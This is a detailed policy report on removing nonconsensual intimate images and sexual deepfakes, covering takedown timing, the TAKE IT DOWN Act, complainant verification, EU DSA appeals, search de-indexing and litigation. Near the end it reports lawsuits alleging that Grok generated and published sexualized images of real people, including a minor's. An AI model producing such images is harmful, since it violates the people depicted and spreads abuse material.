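Truong and colleagues simulated the effect of removing abusive pictures, because it would be unethical to let real ones spread to measure it. Their model contains about 10,000 accounts, connected by follower links from a real Twitter network. In each step, an account can write a new post, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About one post in a hundred is illegal. The model removes illegal posts at random, at a rate set by the parameter τ, and a removed post disappears from every feed.

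The researchers ran the model 70 times without removal and 70 times for each value of τ, from two hours to about two years. They compared the share of illegal posts in the feeds (prevalence), how often accounts saw such posts (impressions) and how many accounts saw at least one (reach).

With mean delays under nine hours, removal cut prevalence, impressions and reach by roughly 95 to 100%. With a mean delay of one day, impressions and reach fell by about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect on prevalence. The estimated mean delays for TikTok and Facebook are between nine hours and 46 days, while those for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are longer than 46 days.

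Most of the benefit of removing a post is lost within the first days, because that is when the post spreads. Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags faded after 17 hours. If a host deletes a post in the second week, most of its audience has already seen it.

The exact thresholds are less certain than the general shape. The model assumes illegal posts are no more appealing than others. If people are especially eager to share them, delays do more damage than it predicts. It also leaves out posts that a platform recommends to people who don't follow the account. Removal is perfect in the model, but in Elena's case a copy had reached another site by the second day. Robustness checks with other networks and amounts of illegal content gave similar results, but they rely on the same assumptions.

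The model also measures exposure across a whole network, not harm to one person. A 60% cut in impressions would improve a platform's statistics, but it would not help Elena much if the remaining 40% included views by her pupils' parents.

On the other hand, the simulation probably understates the value of late removal for someone in her position. It models feeds, where people stop seeing old posts, but not search engines, where a page can appear under a person's name for years. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Pfefferkorn describes victims' fear that the images will come up whenever anyone, including employers and potential partners, looks them up online. Removal after a week is too late to stop the first viewers, but it can still prevent people who search for a victim later from finding the images.

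### Most of the delay may come before the complaint

According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms reported a median time of less than 24 hours from notice to action in their EU transparency reports for 2024. National reports from Germany and Austria for 2022 showed that platforms removed 80% of illegal content within a day. Yet platforms also left illegal posts online for weeks or months.

A few very late removals could explain part of the gap. If a platform removes nine posts after an hour and the tenth after 300 days, the median is one hour and the mean is about 30 days. But late removals cannot explain all of it, since the fitted curve for Facebook implies that half of the removed posts stayed online for more than three weeks. The researchers conclude that much of the delay occurs before anyone detects or reports the content. This is the most likely explanation, but the database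 cannot prove it because it does not record when complaints arrived.

Elena's case follows the same pattern. The following table shows what a faster host and an earlier discovery would each have achieved:

| | Hours before the complaint | Hours after the complaint | Total hours online |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 71 | 42 | 113 |
| The host responds within 2 hours | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| Elena learns of the post after 12 hours | 12 | 42 | 54 |
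| Both | 12 | 2 | 14 |

A 48-hour rule limits only the time from complaint to removal, shown in the second column. Even if every victim complained at the moment of posting, a host that always used its full 48 hours would have a mean delay of two days. In the simulation, removal after a mean delay of one day reduced reach by only 60%. The rule can therefore do little to reduce early viewing on a host that already responds within a day.

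A removal deadline can help a great deal where the host would otherwise not respond. In the audit, X left all 25 pictures online for at least three weeks after the nudity reports. Removal within two days would be a large improvement, both there and on a forum whose operators ignore removal requests. All the response times in this section come from large companies, but Shultz and colleagues found that most sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament are on small, often offshore sites. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly those sites respond, if they do.

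Harlan and colleagues found that during the 48 hours, TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. The other platforms did not explain what they do during this time. Hiding the post from the victim may spare her some distress, but it does not stop other people from seeing it, and it could lead her to believe that the post is gone.

Shortening the time before the complaint is harder. People could find the content sooner by searching for themselves more often, but Harlan and colleagues warn that searching for one's own images can push them up in search results and recommendations. An abusive partner who has installed spyware on the victim's phone may also see the searches.

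Hash matching avoids this work only for pictures that someone has already hashed. For a new fake like Elena's, only the host's own systems or the service that generated the picture can detect it earlier.

A shorter deadline doesn't necessarily reduce the supply either. In a 2026 study cited by Fontana and colleagues, Cuevas and Ribeiro found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people generate sexual deepfakes.

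### Which figures platforms should publish

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require platforms to publish anything about the requests they receive. On the day the removal rules took effect, Pfefferkorn proposed that they add the following to their regular transparency reports:

- the number of removal requests, and the shares granted and rejected as invalid
- how many requests concern adults, minors and people of unknown age
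- the average time to removal
- the number of removals later reversed
- the number of different people for whom someone requested removal
- the names of companies that file requests as agents, and how many each one filed
- how the platform counts a request that falls under several laws, such as one about a minor's nude selfie

She also wants platforms to explain their policies: how they judge whether a request is valid, whether uploaders can appeal, what happens to accounts that attract repeated requests, and how they treat sexual images the Act doesn't cover, such as a deepfake of someone in a bikini. She wants to detect both failures to remove images the Act covers and removals of lawful posts. She thinks the Act could help victims a lot, but expects people to abuse it to take down lawful posts, particularly those of sex workers and transgender people.

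The list is a good start, and platforms should already have most of the data. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises them to be ready to demonstrate compliance and to let people track their requests. They can hardly do this without recording when each request arrived and how it ended.

The average time to removal is not enough on its own, however. Pfefferkorn herself expects platforms to publish it only if it is under 48 hours. It also excludes requests that are never answered. If a platform receives 100 valid requests, grants 60 within an hour and never answers the other 40, its average is still under an hour. A more useful figure would be the share of all requests, including unanswered ones, that received a decision within 48 hours. Platforms should also report separately on requests from people without an account, because they often have to use a different form.

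Notice-to-removal times would still not measure how many people saw the pictures. Truong and colleagues want the EU database to record when a platform detected a post or received a complaint about it, along with simple audience measures such as views and reshares. With those figures, a regulator could distinguish slow responses by a host from late discovery by victims, which need different remedies.

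Snap already publishes a measure of exposure. It estimates that content that broke its rules on sexual material made up 0.00514% of views in the second half of 2025, or about one in 19,500. The figure does not separate intimate images from other sexual content, but it shows that a large platform can measure views as well as response times. Snap released the report six months after the period it covers, so on the same schedule, its figures for the first full half-year under the Act would appear in mid-2027.

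## Checking complaints and reversing wrongful removals

A platform could answer every request within a minute by deleting whatever anyone reported, but it would also delete lawful pictures whenever someone lied or made a mistake. Checking requests first prevents some of these errors, but the picture usually stays visible during the check, and each check requires effort from the person reporting it, who may already be in distress.

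### What a reviewer has to establish

The reviewer needs to know that the complainant is the person shown or acts for her, that the rule covers the picture, and that the person shown did not consent to its publication. Whether the rule covers the picture is usually the easiest to check, because the reviewer only has to look at the picture.

Consent is much harder to check, because the picture rarely shows it. Proskauer's *Take it Down Act Signed into Law* (2025) points out that under the US Act, consent to the creation of an image, or to sharing it with one person, is not consent to its publication. A woman smiling at the camera may therefore be a victim. Pfefferkorn, who criticizes the Act in Techdirt, accepts that the victim's request may be the only way a platform can tell such an image from lawful pornography.

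Complainants can't prove that they never gave consent, because nobody has a document showing that. An uploader who had permission may well have a release form or a message, so it makes more sense to ask the uploader for evidence than the victim.

Reporting can burden victims in other ways. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, notes that some sites make victims open an account first, which can require giving sensitive information for an age check. Branum, who works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, also wants victims to be able to file a request without seeing the picture again. A report button next to the post is convenient, but victims have to see the picture again to use it.

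### Four ways to show who is complaining

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness | Cost to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Someone claims to be the person shown | Anyone can type a name | A few minutes |
| ID document | The complainant's legal name and face | A stolen or forged document | Giving a passport to a company that is showing her picture; impossible for people without ID |
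| Live selfie | A living person resembles the one in the picture | Useless if the face is hidden; AI can fake it | Being photographed at a bad moment; giving up facial data |
| Referral from a trusted organization | A trained person has examined the case | Limited staff and opening hours | Telling another stranger what happened |

None of the four proves that consent was absent. A referral comes closest, because a helpline worker can ask questions and notice contradictions, but this takes time. e-Enfance (2026), whose French helpline for young people closes at 11 p.m., says it spends an average of 60 to 75 minutes on each report. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take at least 10,000 working hours.

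A signed statement is weak evidence that a complaint is genuine. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a November 2026 lawsuit in which one publisher of dog photo books accuses another of hiring a contractor who sent Meta false copyright notices in the plaintiff's name. The contractor allegedly then offered to withdraw the notices if the plaintiff took its pages offline for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee. A similar contractor could also submit a false complaint through a form for reporting intimate images.

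Even so, requiring a passport from everyone would deter many genuine victims to stop a few liars. It's more sensible to hide the picture based on the complainant's statement and ask for stronger proof only if there is a specific reason for doubt, such as an objection from the uploader. The complainant should then be able to choose the kind of proof. A sex worker may prefer a selfie to revealing her legal name, while someone who fears facial recognition may prefer a referral.

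### When the fake does not look like her

ID photos and selfies help only if the reported image resembles the complainant, and a sexual deepfake may not. The body is usually someone else's or entirely generated, so it lacks her scars and tattoos. Face swaps can blend two people's features, and a generator working from a text prompt may get her age or the shape of her face wrong. A strict face comparison could therefore reject her complaint even if everyone at her workplace recognized her.

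The reviewer should therefore ask whether people who know the complainant would think the picture shows her. A caption with her name is good evidence, as is a message from someone who recognized her. The fake has the same pose and background as Elena's portrait on the school's website, so she can link to that portrait. If she writes from her school email address, the reviewer has good reason to believe that she is the teacher in the portrait and doesn't need to see her passport. But using that address should be optional, because the school may be able to read the email.

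Conversely, a woman who looks like a pornographic performer might honestly believe that a genuine picture of the performer is a deepfake of herself. A name in the caption or a matching source photo would usually show whether she is right.

### The free-speech case against the US Act

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, although many civil society groups had warned that people would abuse its removal process. The critics generally accept that victims need help. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers calls nonconsensual intimate imagery "a serious and gendered harm" but the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

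They mainly object that the Act pushes platforms towards removal. It gives uploaders no counter-notice, does not penalize false requests and protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith. Proskauer notes that Section 230 also protects those removals, so an uploader has little chance of winning a lawsuit against the platform. The EFF, a US digital rights group, calls the Act a "one-way censorship ratchet" and argues that 48 hours is too short for small sites to investigate. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, also finds no safeguards against malicious complaints.

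The EFF fears the Act will harm satire, journalism and political speech. Pfefferkorn adds that President Trump vowed to use it against unflattering speech about himself. A platform can lawfully reject a request about a picture with no nudity, so the main danger is that it removes the picture without looking at it, or to avoid a dispute with the administration that enforces the Act. A nude caricature of a politician is a harder case, because the criminal ban exempts images that are a matter of public concern but the removal rules do not.

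Lawful sexual expression is at greater risk of wrongful removal, because the reviewer does see a nude picture and a statement that the person in it never consented. A performer's rival or stalker could exploit this by filing a false complaint, just as they could submit false entries to a hash bank.

There appears to be no public record of anyone abusing the Act's removal process since May 2026. This is weak evidence that abuse is rare, because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on requests or to tell uploaders why a picture was removed. Someone who lost a picture to a false request might not know that anyone had made a request.

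### What defenders can reply

The strongest reply is that most people who will ever see a post see it in the first days, and no tribunal could hear both sides that quickly. A platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but it can't make people forget an intimate one. This argument is weaker when the lawful picture is part of a breaking news story or when a performer's income depends on it.

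A counter-notice modeled on copyright law would also expose people's addresses, including those of sex workers trying to restore their own pictures.

These replies justify fast removal without a hearing, but not denying the uploader an appeal afterwards. Platforms can offer one voluntarily. In *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, Microsoft promises human review of reported cases and a way for users to appeal.

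The replies also don't explain why someone who knowingly lies should face no penalty under the Act. Copying the copyright rule might not help much, though. Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, reports that a federal court in Massachusetts accepted notices based on a sincere belief in infringement, even an unreasonable one. The EFF represents the losing side and plans to appeal.

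### Ten thousand requests under four policies

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how many requests are false, and nobody has published that figure. Microsoft received 1,086 requests to remove nonconsensual intimate images in 2025 and acted on 723 (67%), according to its *Digital Safety Content Report*. The report does not include the reasons for not acting on the other 363. Some may have been incomplete or contained dead links, so the remaining 33% cannot be read as the share of false claims.

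Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 requests and that 500 of them (5%) are false and concern lawful pictures. That is close to the 6.2% of requests on its public copyright form that YouTube judged abusive, but the other numbers are invented:

- The platform can remove or hide a picture 2 hours after the request.
- A review ends 36 hours after the request. It catches 80% of the false requests but also wrongly rejects 4% of the genuine ones.
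- The calculation covers the first 30 days (720 hours), and nobody corrects a final decision during that time.

If the platform removes everything without review, it takes down all 500 lawful pictures, and the 9,500 genuine images stay up for 2 hours each, or 19,000 hours in total. If it reviews first, it removes only 100 lawful pictures. But 9,120 genuine images stay up for 36 hours, and the 380 that it wrongly rejects stay up for all 720:

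9,120 × 36 + 380 × 720 = 601,920 hours

The table adds two policies that hide the picture during the review. Under the last, the platform tells complainants why it doubts their request and keeps the picture hidden for another 48 hours while they reply. Three quarters of the wrongly rejected victims then get the mistake corrected, and none of the false complainants succeed.

| Policy | Lawful pictures removed for good | Hours lawful pictures are offline | Hours genuine images are visible |
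|---|---|---|---|
| Remove without review | 500 | 359,000 | 19,000 |
| Review, then remove | 100 | 68,400 | 601,920 |
| Hide, then review | 100 | 85,400 | 278,920 |
| Hide, review, hear the complainant before restoring | 100 | 104,600 | 79,420 |

Compared with removing everything, reviewing first saves 400 lawful pictures but adds 582,920 hours of exposure, or about two months for each picture saved. Hiding the pictures before review cuts the exposure by more than half and does relatively little harm to the owners of lawful pictures. Most of the remaining exposure comes from genuine victims whom the reviewer did not believe, so letting them reply helps a lot.

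The result depends on the share of requests that are false. If it is 1%, the last policy spares lawful pictures about 51,000 hours offline compared with removing everything, but it leaves images in genuine requests online for 63,000 more hours. Most people would probably consider an hour of exposure worse than an hour offline, so the platform might do better to remove everything and review only when an uploader appeals. At 5%, the case for reviewing every request is much stronger, because the same policy spares lawful pictures 254,000 hours offline and adds 60,000 hours of exposure.

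### What to tell each side

Complainants need to know what the reviewer doubted in order to reply usefully. If Elena were told "We can't tell that this picture shows you", she would know to send the link to her portrait, but she couldn't work that out from "Your report does not violate our guidelines".

The uploader needs to know which post the platform hid, which rule it applied, and how to object, but not who complained. If the uploader says she is the person in the picture, she can take the same selfie or ID check as a complainant. If the uploader claims to have had permission, the reviewer can ask for evidence and check the claim with the complainant without giving the uploader her contact details. Withholding those details protects the complainant's address better than her identity, because an uploader who posted a picture of one woman can usually guess who objected.

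Sanctions for false requests should depend on evidence of lying, not on the number of failed requests. Elena might have to report dozens of copies, and a system that only counts rejections could mistake her for a serial abuser. Someone proven to have lied may later become a victim, so it is safer to require stronger proof of identity for their future requests than to refuse to accept them.

### The European appeal system

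The EU's DSA already contains most of these elements, though nearly all of the results concern content other than intimate images. Under Article 17, platforms must give uploaders reasons for a restriction and tell them how to challenge it. The reasons may identify the complainant only where strictly necessary. Platforms must also tell complainants the decision and their options for redress, but they often do this badly. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the audits that large platforms must undergo and found that auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports.

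#### Internal complaints

Article 20 gives both sides a free appeal to the platform. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed this way. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard analyzed the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints decided. The rate was 46% at TikTok and just under 10% at YouTube.

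These rates show that a second review often changes the decision, but they aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. They also include shopping sites, where most disputes probably have nothing to do with abuse.

Article 23 lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded notices or complaints, a sanction critics say the American law lacks. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in those six months, nearly all at YouTube, but only 438 for unfounded notices. Platforms therefore hardly use the sanction against people who falsely report content.

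#### Out-of-court bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that the process is usually free or cheap for the user and is open to people whose notices a platform rejected. It lists nine bodies, one of which names nonconsensual sharing among its areas of expertise. The bodies' decisions do not bind the platform.

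The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026 about six platforms, mainly Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Appeals Centre accepted about half of them and took 65 days on average to decide. In 72% of its decisions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform did not send the content. When it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

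The default decisions make the system look more favorable to users than it is. Maynard reports that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in late 2025 went against the platform. The Appeals Centre's own figure would be 88% if it included default decisions, so much of users' apparent success may reflect missing files.

In cases about adult nudity and sexual activity, the Appeals Centre overturned 111 of 229 removals (48%), which supports the concern that platforms remove too much lawful material. It also overturned 11 of 18 decisions to leave such content up. Those 18 cases are a very small sample and did not necessarily involve a lack of consent, but platforms evidently make both kinds of mistake.

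Complainants who win a ruling often still don't get what they wanted. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, the German dispute settlement body where Eder and Russo work. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. The early stage of the procedure looks more promising. User Rights first shows the complaint to the platform, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform changed its decision before a ruling. That could help a victim whom a moderator misunderstood. A ruling after 65 days is more useful for restoring a photographer's deleted nude than for stopping the spread of Elena's picture.

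#### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22, platforms must prioritize notices from organizations that a national authority has certified as trusted flaggers. The advantage can be large. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarizes tests by a Slovak organization in which platforms removed over 85% of the illegal hate speech it reported through expert channels. When it used the ordinary channel, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a notice. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up, so a fast decision may still be wrong.

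Even experts seem to find it harder to get intimate images removed. The French flagger Point de Contact sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and 97% led to removal, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. The rate was 99.88% for notifications about child protection, but only 64% for those about nonconsensual intimate images, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. Doubts about consent could explain the gap, since they don't arise with child abuse material, but the adult images may also have been on less cooperative sites.

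Few organizations can offer this route. HateAid's *Rights without Reach* (2025) describes certification as lengthy and burdensome. The priority rule also applies only to online platforms, and Point de Contact wants the EU to extend it to other intermediaries.

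## When the host does not act: search engines, regulators and courts

The forum that shows Elena's picture under her full name has not answered her complaint. She can still approach companies the forum depends on, such as search engines and the firm that runs its server, and authorities that can order someone to act. She can try several at once. Before she starts, she should save a copy of the page with its address and the date, because a judge may later want proof that the picture was there.

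| Where she can go | What she has to show | Who decides | How long it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline | Where the picture is and that it shows her | The site, at the helpline's request | No deadline | The site ignores the helpline too |
| Search engine | The page addresses, that she is the person shown, and that she did not consent | The company's reviewers | Usually one month for a request under EU data protection law | The page stays online |
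| Web host or domain registrar | A breach of the law or of the company's terms | The company's abuse team | Usually no fixed limit | The site moves to another company |
| Payment firm or app store | A breach of the company's rules | The company | Usually no fixed limit | A free forum has no payments to lose |
| Regulator | In Australia, that she did not consent | The regulator, or a court for blocking | 24 hours after an Australian notice, plus the investigation | Operators abroad ignore it; a block covers one country |
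| Court | Evidence for a legal claim | A judge | Days for an urgent order, often years for damages | High costs; nobody can find the defendant |

### Helplines and search engines

Staff at a helpline such as Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline know how to find a website's operators and word a removal request, though they cannot force the site to comply. They also spare the victim from writing to people who may enjoy her distress.

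Whether a removal request works depends on the site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, describe how three large forums treat such requests. The one they call Website A offers no way to make requests and does not appear to honor any. Website B generally seems to comply, and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. On 4chan, an anonymous forum, posts disappear within days, so a request would probably come too late. A helpline could therefore achieve a lot with Website B but probably nothing with Website A.

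A search engine can remove the page from its results without the forum's cooperation. For Elena this may be the most useful step left, because parents find the page by searching for her name. Google has a request form for intimate images, including fakes, and she would need to provide the addresses of the pages. In the EU, she can also use the right to erasure under data protection law. The search engine normally has one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases, and she can take a refusal to the national data protection authority or a court.

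Shultz and colleagues point out that de-indexing under the right to erasure works for only one web address and one person at a time. If the forum moves the page to a new address, Elena may have to start again.

### Search results that outlive the site

Two audits by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found that search results can remain after the authorities close a site. In July 2026, Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments on 160 sites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such sites. For eight of the nine men, the search found only results that no longer led to any content.

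In late September, Shultz and colleagues searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. But these links vary greatly in seriousness:

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery of the member on a live page | 8 |
| A page about the member with a link to a nudifier | 22 |
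| A live page under the member's name, source material or a request for fakes | 11 |
| A search result whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a domain known to have been removed | 26 |

The rows add up to more than 50 because some members appear in several. All eight members in the first row are women, which is about one woman in 35. That is much lower than one in six, but it is a minimum because the method misses images that Google has not indexed under the member's name.

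Some of the weaker links may come from spam pages that use politicians' names to attract visitors, but the sites do not seem to create pages for arbitrary names. When Shultz tested 100 invented names in the July audit, only seven produced hits, and all seven were also the names of real adult performers.

The domain of one of the sites, CFAKE, was seized in June 2026. More than a month later, the July audit still found 47 records from the site in Google. In late September, results from CFAKE came up for ten members of the European Parliament, and results from domains seized by New York prosecutors also came up for ten.

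These results no longer lead to the pictures, but they can still show a woman's name beside the title of a pornographic site. It is unclear how many people see them. The researchers used custom search engines that covered only 20 of the sites at a time, so a result they found might be far down the list in an ordinary search.

Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain automatically once the authorities have seized it. This would be an easy improvement. Nobody would have to assess individual pictures, and the risk to lawful content would be small because the pages are already offline.

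### Web hosts, payment firms and app stores

Every website needs a server and a domain name. Public records usually identify the registrar that sold the name and often the company that runs the server, though a content delivery service can hide the server company. In the EU, companies that rent out server space count as hosts under the Digital Services Act, so Elena can send them the same kind of notice she would send a social network. Registrars don't have the same duty to handle these notices and act mainly under their own terms.

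These companies usually can't delete one picture from a forum without cutting off the whole site, and they have good reason to hesitate if most of the site is lawful discussion. The most realistic outcome for Elena is that the server company forwards her complaint and the forum's operator takes it more seriously than her first one.

Some operators have prepared their sites for this kind of pressure. Website A has several copies at different addresses, uses multiple registrars and keeps changing the providers that direct visitors to its servers. Its records point to Belize. If one supplier drops it, it can probably return at another address.

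Payment firms can hurt nudifiers that charge for images, but they have little influence over a free forum. Even paid services can adapt, as Civitai, a model-sharing platform, did when it turned to cryptocurrency after losing card payments in 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite this example and conclude from earlier research that financial pressure has had limited deterrent effects.

App stores can make nudifiers harder to find. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. But victims have little legal leverage over the stores. In September 2026, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a lawsuit over fraudulent investment apps on Google Play, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may file an amended complaint.

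Medeiros and colleagues are more optimistic about companies that host models. They regard Civitai's ban on models of real people as proof that such companies can act effectively, even though many of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face.

### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

The closure of MrDeepfakes in May 2025, after a service provider dropped it, is the best-known success of infrastructure pressure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether the closure reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes elsewhere. They treated the closure and the House of Representatives' vote for the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier as a single shock, and collected posts from Website A, Website B and 4chan between November 2024 and September 2025.

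To estimate what would have happened without the shock, they used a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of other pornographic sections of the same forum, which should be less affected by the closure:

predicted posts in week t = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

Here x₁(t) is the number of posts in the first comparison section in week t, and so on for the other sections. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the prediction matched the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock. The estimated effect is the gap between actual and predicted posts after the shock.

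They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the shock had targeted that section. If the deepfake section ranks first, it had the largest departure from its prediction after the shock, relative to the prediction's error before it.

| Section | Average gap, posts per week | Approximate posts per week over the whole period | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1,500 | 1 of 27 |
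| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 900 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 200 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 500 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 10,000 | 1 of 10 |

Sharing therefore rose on all three forums, though not in every section. The 4chan result matters most for people like Elena. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from its requests board, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake, and most targets seemed to be private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

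The study is good evidence that activity on these forums did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase. Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, weeks before the closure and around the time of a British compliance deadline. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April, and its first place among only ten sections could occur by chance one time in ten. Better image generators could also have increased the number of AI fakes without affecting other pornography, and the estimate of the closure's effect would then include theirs.

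The study also can't show that MrDeepfakes users moved to the three forums, because it didn't track individual people. It has no data on what disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so it can't establish whether the total number of deepfakes rose or fell. It provides little evidence about the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules, which didn't take effect until a year later.

The study is a reason to doubt that closing one site will reduce the supply of fakes. It does not justify leaving such sites open, because a woman whose pictures were on MrDeepfakes may still have benefited from its closure, even if other people posted more fakes elsewhere.

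### Regulators and court orders

The Australian regulator can send a removal notice to the company that hosts a website as well as to the website itself, so it can still act if a forum doesn't respond. In the United States, the FTC doesn't decide individual complaints. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. These orders are meant for services that seriously fail in their duties, and a single picture would rarely justify one.

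Enforcement across borders is slow and easy to evade. Ofcom has fined 4chan, which is challenging the regulator's authority. The operators of Website B said they would follow British rules on age checks but encouraged visitors to use a VPN, which can make a visitor appear to be in another country.

Shultz found that members of parliament were no less exposed in countries with specific deepfake laws. This probably reflects enforcement more than the laws themselves. Many of the laws are recent, and a national law has little effect on a foreign site.

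A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to remove the picture or not to share it again. To get one urgently, Elena would typically have to show that she has a good legal claim and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. European courts can issue these orders against hosts.

In the United States, an order against the uploader does not necessarily bind the host. In 2018, the California Supreme Court held that Yelp did not have to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory, because Section 230 protected the company. Some hosts and search engines act voluntarily when they receive a court order, but an anonymous operator in another country may ignore it.

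### Finding out who posted the picture

An injunction or a claim for damages is of little use until the victim knows whom to sue. In the United States, she can begin without a name:

1. She sues an unknown person, usually called John or Jane Doe.
2. She asks the judge for permission to request evidence early. Many courts require enough evidence to support her claim and an attempt to notify the anonymous user, who may object.
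3. She sends the host a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, for the account's email address, its IP addresses and the times they were used.
4. She sends another subpoena to the internet provider that assigned the IP address, asking which customer was using it.
5. She replaces "Doe" with the name.

A copyright owner, in Elena's case the school or the photographer, can get a subpoena from a court clerk under the DMCA without filing a lawsuit.

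The search can fail if the host never kept logs or has deleted them, if the uploader used a VPN, or if the customer shares the connection with a household. Because logs may be deleted, Elena should ask the social network to preserve its records as soon as she finds the post. Since she suspects a former colleague, she could also sue him directly and seek his records from the nudifier, if she can identify it.

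A host may not respond promptly even to the police. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a young woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images of her from a childhood photo. She alleges that xAI reported the original photo to NCMEC but not the generated images, and that it did not respond when investigators asked for those images and the IP address.

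### Damages and the DEFIANCE Act

Many US states let victims sue the person who shared an intimate image, but not all of these laws clearly cover fakes. California's does, and victims there can claim fixed damages without proving a financial loss. Since 2026, they can also sue people and companies that knowingly help share sexual deepfakes.

A federal law from 2022 allows lawsuits over real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend this right to sexually explicit deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared such an image, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it. They would have to show that the defendant knew, or recklessly ignored, that the victim had not consented. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead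 claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits.

The bill would solve several of Elena's problems. She could sue under a pseudonym, and labeling the picture as fake would not protect the person who made it. She would have ten years from discovering the picture to sue, but she would still have to identify the uploader, and she could collect little of a $150,000 judgment if the defendant had no money.

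The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but as of early December the House had not voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, asked House members again in November to pass the bill. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), citing unnamed sources, says Republican leaders held it back to deny Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a success. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before this Congress ends.

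### Lawsuits against xAI

Suing the developer avoids having to find an anonymous uploader and targets a defendant that can pay. The main test of this approach is a proposed class action in California over Grok's sexualized images. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lead plaintiff posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The TAKE IT DOWN Act probably doesn't cover such a picture.

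The case began in January 2026, and the parties spent much of the year arguing about procedure. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas. xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted these terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. In September, the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Elena has never used Grok, so a developer would find it harder to enforce such terms against her.

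The judge had already allowed the plaintiffs to remain pseudonymous. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that he considered their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. Pseudonymity matters because suing under a victim's real name can draw new attention to the picture.

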